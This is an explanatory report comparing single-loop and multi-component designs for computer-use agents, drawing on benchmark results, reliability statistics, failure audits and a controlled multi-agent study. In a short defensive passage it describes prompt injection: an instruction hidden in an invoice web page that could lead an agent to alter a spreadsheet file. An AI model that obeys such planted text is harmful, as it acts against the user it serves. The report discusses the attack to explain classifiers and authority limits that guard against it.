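# Computer-use agents: one policy loop or several components, and what the choice does to reliability and oversight

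## What a computer-use agent does, and the ways to divide its work

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and often with code as well. It fills in web forms, edits documents, sorts files and moves information between programs that aren't otherwise connected. Its central component is a large language model that can read images as well as text.

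A builder can give one such model the whole task or divide the task among several. One model might plan, another find the buttons and another check the result, or a team of models might work on different parts at once. The choice may change how often the system finishes its work. It also affects how well anyone can check that work, how easily an engineer can trace a mistake, and how many parts of the system can open files, send messages or spend money.

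### One turn of the loop

A user might ask a computer-use agent to copy the total from an invoice in a browser tab into the March row of a budget spreadsheet open in another window. *OS Agents*, a survey by Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), describes such an agent by its environment (here a desktop), its observation space (what the model receives from the desktop) and its action space (what the model can do to it).

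The harness is the software around the model that supplies its observations, tools, memory and limits. It begins the turn by capturing a screenshot and sending it to the model with the user's request. Some harnesses send the page's structure as text, either instead of the screenshot or alongside it. The model generates reasoning, for example that the total is further down the page, and returns an action, such as scrolling at a given point. The harness performs the scroll and sends back a new screenshot, which shows the total. In later turns, the agent brings the spreadsheet to the front, clicks the empty cell, types the figure and saves the file. The loop stops when the model returns no further action or reaches a limit on turns.

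The model never controls the machine directly. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the developer's application receives each of the model's requests, turns it into a real mouse or keyboard event and returns the result. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a similar guide, calls this application the harness and describes it as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". The harness can therefore block any action the model requests.

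Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the cycle as three short equations:

α_t = π(h_t)  o_t = E(α_t)  h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (α_t, o_t)

At step t, the model's decision rule π selects an action α from the history h. The environment E returns an observation o, and the harness appends the action and observation to the history (⊕ means "append"). The history starts with only the task instruction. It has to fit in the model's context, the amount of text and imagery the model can take in at once, so the harness cuts part of it when it grows too long. This can easily happen over several hundred screenshots, though it will not happen on a six-action errand.

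Current products allow more than one action per turn. Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot request together. Anthropic tells developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure, since the typing goes wherever the click put the cursor. OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a script that operates the interface, with loops and conditions if needed. Both methods save turns, but the model then takes several actions between screenshots.

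Grounding means turning a description such as "the empty cell in the March row" into the exact place or element to act on. It is a separate skill from knowing which cell needs a click. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* says, "If clicks don't land where they should, nothing downstream works." For an agent that works from screenshots, the place is a pair of pixel coordinates, and a simple scaling error can make them wrong. If the harness halves a screenshot's width and height before sending it, a click that the model puts at (512, 300) belongs at (1024, 600) on the real display, and it will land in the wrong place unless the harness converts the coordinates.

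### What the screen does not show

The invoice total appears on screen as pixels, but it also exists as text in the structure of the web page, and the spreadsheet exists as a file on disk. Such files, databases and page structure make up the program state, which code can read directly. *StateAct* (2026), a paper on an agent that works mainly this way, lists mail stores, browser profiles and application databases as typical places where desktop programs keep their state. An agent with access to code might finish the whole errand without clicking anything. Some researchers also argue that screenshots discard information that the program state preserves.

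A computer-use agent never has a complete view of the machine. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action moves the machine to a new state and the agent observes only part of that state. The reward depends on the machine's true state, not on what the screen shows. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) lists what may be hidden at any moment: the filesystem, background processes, open browser tabs, login cookies and content that changes by itself.

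Even the errand can run into this sort of trouble. The login to the invoicing site may have expired, so that the next click leads to a password page. Two budget files may have nearly the same name. A script that reads the spreadsheet from disk will miss the user's unsaved edits in the open window. Koh and colleagues point out that information visible in an earlier part of a task often cannot be observed again in a later part, which is a problem if a page with a confirmation number on it has been closed.

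Agents handle all this badly. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), they scored lowest on tasks that required them to work out facts nobody had stated, keep track of many items at once, choose between conflicting sources, or notice changes made midway. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded and continues without checking. On the errand, the agent could report success even though the file never saved.

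### Where one agent ends and several begin

Because so much is out of view, the model relies on its history, which holds whatever it has already seen. Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one with a single "reasoning locus", in which "all perception, planning, and action occur within a single sequential loop" under one instance of a language model. A system still counts as single-agent if the model calls tools or reviews its own work. In this arrangement, the single policy loop, one model observes, reasons and acts in turn, with one continuous history.

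An agent that uses several interfaces can still run as a single loop. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on code and file operations and about 37% on the graphical interface, all inside one loop.

In a decomposed system, two or more separately prompted or trained models share a task. Two copies of the same model count as two components if each has its own history, because the second receives only what the first passes on. A handoff is the passing of instructions, results, files or machine state from one component to another. Kim and colleagues argue that handoffs have an unavoidable drawback, because the sender has to compress everything it has seen into a message.

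The line between a single agent and one with several components is somewhat blurry. Anthropic runs classifiers on the screenshots that go back to Claude to detect prompt injection, which is text or images in the environment that a model mistakes for instructions. These classifiers are separately trained models, but they don't plan or choose actions, so it makes more sense to treat them as part of the harness and call the agent single.

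### Three ways to cut the same errand

One option is to divide the work by role. A planner holds the user's request and issues the next step in words, such as "click the empty cell in the March row." A grounding model, trained to locate things on a screen, converts those words into coordinates. A checker, which judges whether an action, a subtask or the whole task was done correctly, then inspects the spreadsheet for the right figure. All three work on the same machine, and every click requires at least one handoff between them. The grounding model needs only a short description and a screenshot, and it has no information about invoices.

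Dividing the work by interface gives each component its own means of acting. In *CoAct-1* (2025), a manager divides the task, revises the plan and assigns each part either to a Programmer, which writes code and reads the output over several rounds, or to a GUI (graphical user interface) Operator, which uses the screen. For the errand, the GUI Operator might read the total from the invoice page and the Programmer might write it into the file. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) similarly pairs screen actions with a command-line role. Both act on one virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can start, copy and reset, so each can use files the other saves.

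The third way to divide the work is by subtask. Each subtask goes to a subagent, a model instance with its own context, which reports back to a manager. In Koh and colleagues' system, the manager draws up a graph of the subtasks and their dependencies. It launches every subtask whose prerequisites are complete, up to four at a time in the main experiments, and updates the graph as reports arrive. The subagents are identical, and each runs an ordinary screenshot-and-action loop on its own virtual machine. The machines share no disk, so the manager must also decide which files to copy between them.

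The errand is poorly suited to being split between subagents, because one would have to wait while another fetched the total. In the handoff, "1,284.50" might also arrive without its currency or the page's note that tax was extra. Splitting the work looks more useful with twelve invoices on twelve websites, because twelve subagents could read them in any order.

Real systems combine these divisions. *StateAct* divides the work by interface, with a main agent that works through code and subagents for the screen and the web. It also adds a checker, an independent "finish gate" that rereads the actual files before the system can end the task. Designers must also choose which agents can message each other. Kim and colleagues distinguish independent agents whose outputs are simply joined together, centralised teams that report to a manager, decentralised teams whose members all message one another,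 and hybrids that have a manager and some direct contact between members. Both *CoAct-1* and the system of Koh and colleagues are centralised.

Suppose the March row ends up with the wrong figure. In a single loop, an engineer has one history to read. In a divided system, the planner may have picked the wrong invoice, the screen operator may have misread a digit, or the handoff may have dropped something, and in each case the checker also missed the error. A single loop, however, might have had no independent checker at all. Dividing the work can also limit each component's authority, meaning the accounts, files, applications and actions open to it. If the component that reads the web page has no access to the spreadsheet, a malicious instruction hidden in the invoice cannot make that component alter the file directly. A split could therefore help or harm in each of these respects. Its effect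 is harder to judge because divided systems often come with stronger models, more computation or better tools, any of which might explain a higher score.

### The benchmarks behind the numbers

Success is the easiest of these things to measure, and much of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. Many evaluations use only 361 because eight tasks depend on Google Drive. Each task starts on a virtual machine in a prepared state, perhaps with a half-finished document open. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, such as whether the Amazon cookies are gone from the browser or a table contains the right values, regardless of how the agent got there. A few tasks are impossible by design, and the agent gets credit for those by declaring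 failure.

These tasks are short. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and an agent needs roughly 30 steps. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the tasks one by one and estimated that about 15% need only a terminal and that scripts could replace much of the screen work in another 30%. A system may therefore score higher on OSWorld by adding a component that writes code, without getting better at operating a screen.

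XLANG Lab, which maintains the OSWorld benchmark, announced a repaired version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025). The lab had collected some 300 complaints about changed websites, ambiguous instructions and scripts that marked correct answers wrong. It mostly rewrote the scripts and avoided changing the tasks where it could. Scores from before and after the repair are not comparable, and Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. The top entry had reached 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table. This leaves little room for the benchmark to show differences between designs.

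OSWorld 2.0 is a different and much harder test. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on each. In one workflow, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the policy, match receipts against bank records, find an employee number in an old report, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. A simulated user answers questions if the agent asks.

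Scoring is again based only on the final state, but with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Binary success is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. Partial success is the average credit across all tasks, including unfinished ones. An agent that satisfies 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints earns 96% partial credit for that task but nothing towards the binary score. It may still have failed the user, for example by filling in an expense claim without submitting it. The best configuration in *OSWorld 2.0*, a single loop running Claude Opus 4.8, reached 54.8% partial success and 20.6% binary success.

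Two further benchmarks use live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. A human or a language model marks each task as pass or fail. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has 200 long tasks that span several sites. The researchers based 90 on people's real browsing histories, wrote 30 themselves, and had a language model generate the other 80 from hand-written examples. A model grades each task against about six requirements, giving both an average score and a stricter count of tasks that meet every requirement.

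## Measuring the single loop first

Before splitting a single loop into components, a builder needs to run it on the real workload, several times per task, to find out how often it fails and why. A split can only fix failures that the single loop has. On the invoice errand, for example, a dedicated grounding model won't help an agent that already clicks accurately but keeps opening the wrong budget file.

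The baseline also has to be fair, because changing the harness can affect scores as much as changing the architecture might. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 13.9% to 18.2% binary success when the harness let it issue several tool calls per turn. In *cua-speedrun*, a study of agents' speed and cost (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason briefly, scored 61.8% on OSWorld in one harness and 75.6% in another. With more reasoning, it scored slightly higher in the first harness. If a builder compares a carefully tuned team of models with a single loop on default settings, the tuning may explain the whole difference.

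Baselines also go out of date. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 76.9% partial success for GPT-6 Astra on 52 selected OSWorld 2.0 tasks. A few months earlier, the best configuration in the original paper had reached 54.8% on the full set. The two sets differ, but splitting the agent into components may no longer be worthwhile with the newer model, even if it looked worthwhile with the older one.

### How small errors add up

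Suppose a task needs N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all of them succeed is p^N. With 99% reliability per step:

0.99^30 ≈ 0.74  0.99^318 ≈ 0.04

The agent finishes 74% of tasks at OSWorld's typical length of 30 steps, but only 4% at 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0. Its chance of finishing a task falls below one half at 69 steps.

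Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its slips. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, so the agent finishes about 73% of the long tasks (0.999^318 ≈ 0.73), ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. Over a long task, repairing slips can help as much as making a tenth as many. Current agents do little of this repair work. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that recovery and repair made up less than 7% of the activity of every model it analysed, although that share doesn't show how many slips each model fixed.

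The formula assumes that every step is necessary, that reliability stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers. Real tasks break all of these assumptions. An agent that scrolls past the invoice total can scroll back without affecting the result, but opening the wrong invoice spoils everything it does afterwards.

Measured success rates depart from the formula in both directions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests long chains of calls to software services, with no screen involved. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments individually, which predicts about 35% success on a chain of 20. It actually passed 72.7%, partly because the benchmark grades the middle of a chain less strictly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the opposite for a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, which finished 22.2% of long tasks when the formula predicted 33.0%, probably because agents tend to persist with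 a mistake once they have made it. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful null model, not an established law. It describes runs as either going fine or going badly off track. A builder can still use the formula as a baseline. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a constant failure rate would give an agent a half-life, and that departures from a constant rate may indicate what is going wrong. For example, if failures cluster late in a run, the long history is a plausible cause.

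As a rough check, an effective reliability of 99.4% per step would give about 83% success at 30 steps and 15% at 318. These figures are close to the 79 to 83% that leading agents scored on OSWorld and the 13.9% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. The match may be a coincidence, since the benchmarks differ in much more than length. Within OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none that take over 163 minutes.

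### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single run per task cannot show whether an agent is dependable. Two measures of repeated runs are in common use. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent files a weekly expense report correctly 80% of the time, then over three weeks:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%  pass^3 = 0.8³ = 51.2%

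Pass^k is usually the measure that matters to a user, who needs the report to be right every week. Pass@k matters when failed attempts do no harm and a person or checker can pick out a successful one. That might work for drafts made on disposable virtual machines, but discarding a failed attempt doesn't reverse a payment to the wrong account.

The average success rate may not distinguish an agent that lacks some ability from one that is inconsistent. The first might always complete eight tasks out of ten and never the other two, while the second completes each of the ten 80% of the time. Both average 80%, but their pass^3 scores, which measure the chance of completing a task in all three attempts, are 80% and 51%.

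To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)  pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. The tester then averages the estimates over tasks.

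In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3, with GPT-5 as its model, ten times on each OSWorld task. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so on roughly two tasks in five it succeeded in some runs but not others.

They then looked for causes. Removing the randomness in how a model picks its words helped two small models and hurt a third. Rewriting the instructions to make the success criteria explicit helped more, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers took those criteria from the scoring scripts, which ordinary users don't have, so the gains are probably an upper estimate. They still suggest that some apparent unreliability comes from vague requests, which adding components would not clarify.

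Another cause is that the agent plans a familiar job from scratch each time. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, compiled recurring workflows into code to avoid this. The agent attempts the task once, and a model converts the recording into a program that fixes the order of steps, the loops and the variables. While it runs, the program still calls a model to find a button or to check a condition, such as whether a menu has opened. Two judge models inspect trial runs. If they reject one, the agent continues from where the run failed, and a coding model revises the program. None of these models has access to the benchmark's scoring script.

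On 361 OSWorld tasks, the ordinary agent with GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 55.9% of single runs but solved only 34.6% of tasks in all three attempts (pass^3). The compiled programs were no better than the agent on single runs, at 53.6%, but their pass^3 was 50.4%. With Claude Opus 5, the ordinary agent was already fairly consistent (74.1% on single runs and 68.4% pass^3), and the programs raised pass^3 only to 72.0%. On ScienceBoard, a set of 169 tasks in scientific software, the programs raised pass^3 by 12 to 13 points with either model. A program cost 15 to 217 times less to run than the agent, and the savings covered the cost of building it after 3 to 27 runs.

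These results depended on the revisions as well as on consistency. When Suh and colleagues converted recordings to code and skipped the revisions, the programs were just as consistent but wrong more often. For the main results, the researchers also built and tested each program on the same task. In a separate test, they built programs on variants of 40 tasks with different dates, file names or settings, and these programs solved 55.0% of the original tasks three times out of three.

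The method did worse on OSWorld 2.0, where its programs scored 16.8% on strict pass^3, against 22.4% for the ordinary agent. The programs averaged 970 lines and made mistakes when they recomputed values that the agent had read off the screen. For short jobs that recur, replacing part of the agent with code looks like a better way to reduce inconsistency than adding more agents, but it doesn't yet work for long jobs.

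### Sorting the failures

Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed, 57 of them from OSWorld. Two language models labelled every run from its screenshots, reasoning and actions. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

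The audit found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the scoring script rejected work the agent had done, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on automated checking, offers some support. Its checker passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official script had marked as failures, and about 18 of them were correct.

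For OSWorld alone, the share of wrong verdicts was 17.5%. If that share held for an agent scored as failing one task in six, about three percentage points of its measured failure rate would be scoring errors. Splitting the loop into components for an expected gain of three points could then be an attempt to fix tasks the agent had already completed.

Dong and colleagues then labelled each of the 122 genuine failures by its earliest decisive mistake. Checking and feedback failures made up 39.3%, planning failures 35.2%, and execution and grounding errors 13.9%. The most common single fault, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. A harness could flag such repetition by comparing successive screenshots, without a second model. The researchers have not tested such a rule, and slow page loads might trigger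 it falsely.

These proportions are uncertain. The two language models agreed only moderately on causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. The audit also covered no runs marked as successes, so it doesn't measure how often benchmarks count failed runs as successes.

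A final verdict also doesn't show how far an agent got. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. People labelled over 67,000 details of recorded runs, such as which subgoal a step aimed at and whether it made progress. The researchers used these labels to test how well a language model could judge the runs, then used that model to score the agents.

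Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The tasks are longer than OSWorld's, involve more applications and include unfamiliar versions of Linux, so the gap isn't evidence that closer grading exposed hidden failures.

The subgoal scores are more informative. Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals. If its failures had been independent, it would have finished only about a quarter of the tasks (0.856^9 ≈ 0.25). It finished three quarters, so the failures must cluster in a minority of tasks. This clustering would be expected if an early failure blocks everything after it, in which case the first error in a run is the most useful one to find.

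Wang and colleagues also measured how often each kind of action made progress. Clicks made progress 89% of the time for Claude Opus 5 but only 39% for MiniMax M3, an openly downloadable model that often missed its target. A separate grounding model might therefore help MiniMax M3 a lot but Claude Opus 5 only a little. Claude Opus 5 had a different problem, spending 59 steps on irrelevant actions in one run.

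The judge was nearly as good as a person at deciding whether a subgoal was complete (94.1% correct, against 95.6% for independent human reviewers). It was much worse at deciding whether a step made progress, and the click figures are based on those decisions. Labeling errors probably don't explain large gaps such as 89% against 39%, but they may explain small differences between models.

A builder can sort a few dozen failed runs by hand in much the same way, first discarding those with wrong verdicts or broken tasks. For each remaining run, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) suggests marking the "first consequential error", the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowers the chance of finishing. Harmless exploration doesn't count. Its reviewers also note whether the task was complete before the agent stopped, because an agent that finishes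 the work and then gives a badly formatted answer needs a different fix.

### Where the time goes

An agent can also fail its user by being too slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks. Planning and reflection took 75 to 94% of the time, and finding coordinates took about 3 to 6%. One task took over 40 minutes. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each call included the history of all previous steps. Agent S2 was itself a divided system, with GPT-4.1 planning and reflecting and a smaller model finding coordinates, so these figures partly reflect the time added by extra model calls.

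An extended version of *OSWorld-Human* adds a second system, GTA1, which generates several candidate actions at each step and uses a judge model to choose one. On one task that both systems completed, GTA1 took nearly twice as long as Agent S2, although the number of steps was similar (54 versus 50).

Agents have become much faster since then. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 selected OSWorld tasks and scored 90.8%. The machine's processing took 12.7 seconds of that, and most of the rest was the model's time, so the old pattern still holds. *PastForward* (2026) likewise found that model calls took 77% of the time per step for an agent running on a phone.

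Much of the speed comes from taking several actions per response. When the researchers limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, at a higher reasoning effort, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Returning screenshots almost immediately increased the average task time from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, because some screenshots arrived before the program had updated its window and the agent had to look again.

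A planner or checker that runs at every step lengthens the part of the work that already takes longest. Parallel subagents might still save time overall on work that can be split up, such as the twelve invoices.

### Matching the failure to a split

For each kind of failure, the table lists the simplest repair within the single loop and the split that might address it. The splits in the last column are candidates to test against the baseline.

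| What the runs show | Try first in the single loop | Split that could address it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work marked as failed, or an impossible task | Repair the test | None |
| Different guesses at a vague request | State the success criteria, or let the agent ask | None |
| Right target, but the click misses | Check the coordinate scaling | A separate grounding model |
| The same action repeated with no effect, or no look at the result | Have the harness flag unchanged screens | An independent checker |
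| A forgotten constraint, or a plan that goes in circles | Keep a written task list in the history | A planner that holds the request |
| Long screen work on data that code can read | Give the agent a code tool | A component that writes code |
| A history that grows too long over many independent items | Summarise finished items | One subagent per item |
| A short recurring job that succeeds only on some runs | Compile it into code | None |
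| A screen that changes before the click arrives | Shorten the reasoning before each action | None, since handoffs add delay |

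## When splitting helps and when it hurts

Sorting the failures shows which split might help, but splitting also takes more time and money and loses context, and people who build agents disagree about when it is worth it. *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that every action carries unwritten decisions, so agents that see only part of each other's work will make conflicting choices. With the twelve invoices, for example, one subagent might record totals with tax and another without. Cognition advised keeping one agent with the full history.

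The same year, Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* described a lead agent that sends several subagents to search the web at once. Anthropic found that this system did better than a single agent at research but used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for) as an ordinary chat. A single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic also said the design is a poor fit for tasks in which the agents depend heavily on one another. The two companies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cognition had coding in mind, where one part of the work constrains the next, while Anthropic was describing web searches, which can often run separately.

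Anthropic still reports gains from using teams of agents. A table in R&D World (2026) lists its models' scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. The table doesn't include token counts, so extra computation may explain some or all of the gains.

### A controlled comparison

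Kim and colleagues tried to remove that confound by changing only how the agents were arranged. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using a single agent and four kinds of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). One older model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

All configurations used the same prompts and tools, and each team shared roughly the same total budget as a single agent. The single agent got up to ten rounds of reasoning and action. Teams usually had three workers, and each worker in a centralised team got three rounds before reporting to the manager. Reasoning averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The budgets were not completely matched, since centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Centralised teams also achieved about a third as many successes per token.

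The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Work involved | Single agent | Best team reported | Worst team reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
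| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |
| Workbench | Office tasks through 16 software functions | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |

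Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%), but that average combines very large gains and very large losses. The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could follow regulatory news while a second went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent did these tasks one at a time and searched less widely.

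PlanCraft has no such parts. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although the first two jobs didn't need separate agents. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning. Copying one invoice total into a spreadsheet seems much more like making the diorite wall than like answering the financial questions.

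Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same company within centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, strong subagents under a weak manager did better than weak subagents under a strong manager (42% against 37% with Claude models). With 100 tasks, each gap could be chance, but all three favoured strong subagents. A builder who can afford the better model in only one role might try it in the subagents first.

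### The 45% threshold and the tool penalty

To explain the pattern, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In the formula, extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises, and beyond about 45% they start to hurt. This is plausible because an agent that succeeds 35% of the time leaves 65 points to gain and one that succeeds 90% of the time leaves only ten, while coordination adds overhead in both cases. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold matched the results for 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark.

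There are clear exceptions, though. On the financial questions, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% in centralised teams. Decentralised teams improved on Workbench, where a single agent scored 62.9%, while centralised teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34.4%. Anthropic reports gains on BrowseComp over single-agent scores above 84%, although those teams may have had more computation.

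The statistics are also weaker than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, after correcting for similarity among results from the same benchmark. But that p-value is for the positive coefficient on the single agent's score, which mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for a team. A different coefficient measures diminishing returns, the one on the single agent's score multiplied by the number of agents (−0.236), and its p-value after the same correction is 0.105. The location of the threshold depends on a third coefficient, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero either. So 45% is a reasonable prompt to ask whether a team is worth trying, but it isn't a cut-off.

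The evidence for a penalty on tool-heavy tasks is even weaker. Kim and colleagues argue that agents sharing a fixed budget have too little left to handle many tools. They base this on a negative coefficient (−0.096) for efficiency (success relative to the number of turns) multiplied by the number of tools. Its p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 after the correction, and only one of the six benchmarks has more than seven tools. The negative sign also counts against their argument when taken by itself, because single agents are the most efficient systems in the study and the sign means that their advantage shrinks as tools multiply. That would fit the result on Workbench, the benchmark with 16 tools, where decentralised teams beat the single agent. The penalty is therefore not an established reason to avoid splitting an agent that has many tools.

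### How errors spread through a team

The paper's best-known figures are for trace-level error amplification, an estimate, based on the tokens in the execution logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The value is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents. The last figure does not mean that independent agents are 17 times as likely to fail, which would be impossible because single agents already failed 53.4% of the time.

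Task failure rates differed far less. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed 1.01 times as often. Trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658). The design also put independent agents at a disadvantage, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

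Central checking can still make a large difference when every part of a task has to be right. Suppose a task has five required subtasks, each of which fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. Without checking, the chance that the whole task fails is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

If a manager catches and repairs three in four errors, each subtask fails only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 0.975^5 ≈ 0.12

The failure rate falls from 41% to 12%. This assumes that the manager never rejects correct work and that repairs don't take time or steps the task needs. A single loop with equally good checks would improve just as much, so the gain is not in itself a reason to use a team.

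The error logs provide some evidence that checking by a manager helps. Centralised teams contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 12.3 to 18.7% for the baseline, and omitted necessary information in 8.3%, compared with 15.8 to 25.2%. The lower omission rate is surprising if handoffs lose context, though these tasks were short and had little history to lose. More communication did not bring further improvement. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same job, affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrids.

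### How far the findings reach

The regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for about 36% (R² = 0.360). The coordination measures together therefore add very little to predicting a system's success rate.

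The formula is more useful for choosing between arrangements. It identified the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three, but another arrangement did better each time. Teams still helped all three models. The best arrangement raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Two of the original benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of their scores is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

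None of the six benchmarks has a desktop with windows, a mouse and screenshots. Agents that share one desktop can cover each other's windows or move the cursor at the wrong moment, and no task in the study could expose that problem. The study also couldn't test whether subagents help by keeping each history short, which is one of the main arguments for them, because its single agents stopped after ten rounds. A task on OSWorld 2.0 can take hundreds of steps. The general lesson that a team helps when the work has separable parts and hurts when each step depends on the last probably carries over to computer use, but the study's numbers may not.

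### One model, alone and inside a framework

For desktop work, the closest thing to a controlled test is to compare the same model alone and inside a larger system. The official OSWorld-Verified board lists such systems as agentic frameworks. Xie and colleagues say their team runs the listed entries itself, in one environment. In Yutori's copy of the board from 7 August 2026, the best single model was Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, and the best framework was Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

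The 4.2-point gap is about 15 tasks, and it can't be attributed to architecture. The board doesn't list a model for the framework, which might use a stronger one or several. The framework could also run code, while the Fable 5 entry had no separate channel for running code. Each score also comes from a single run. Agent S3 with GPT-5, one of the few systems on the board with repeated runs, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs. If other systems vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so chance could produce a good part of the gap.

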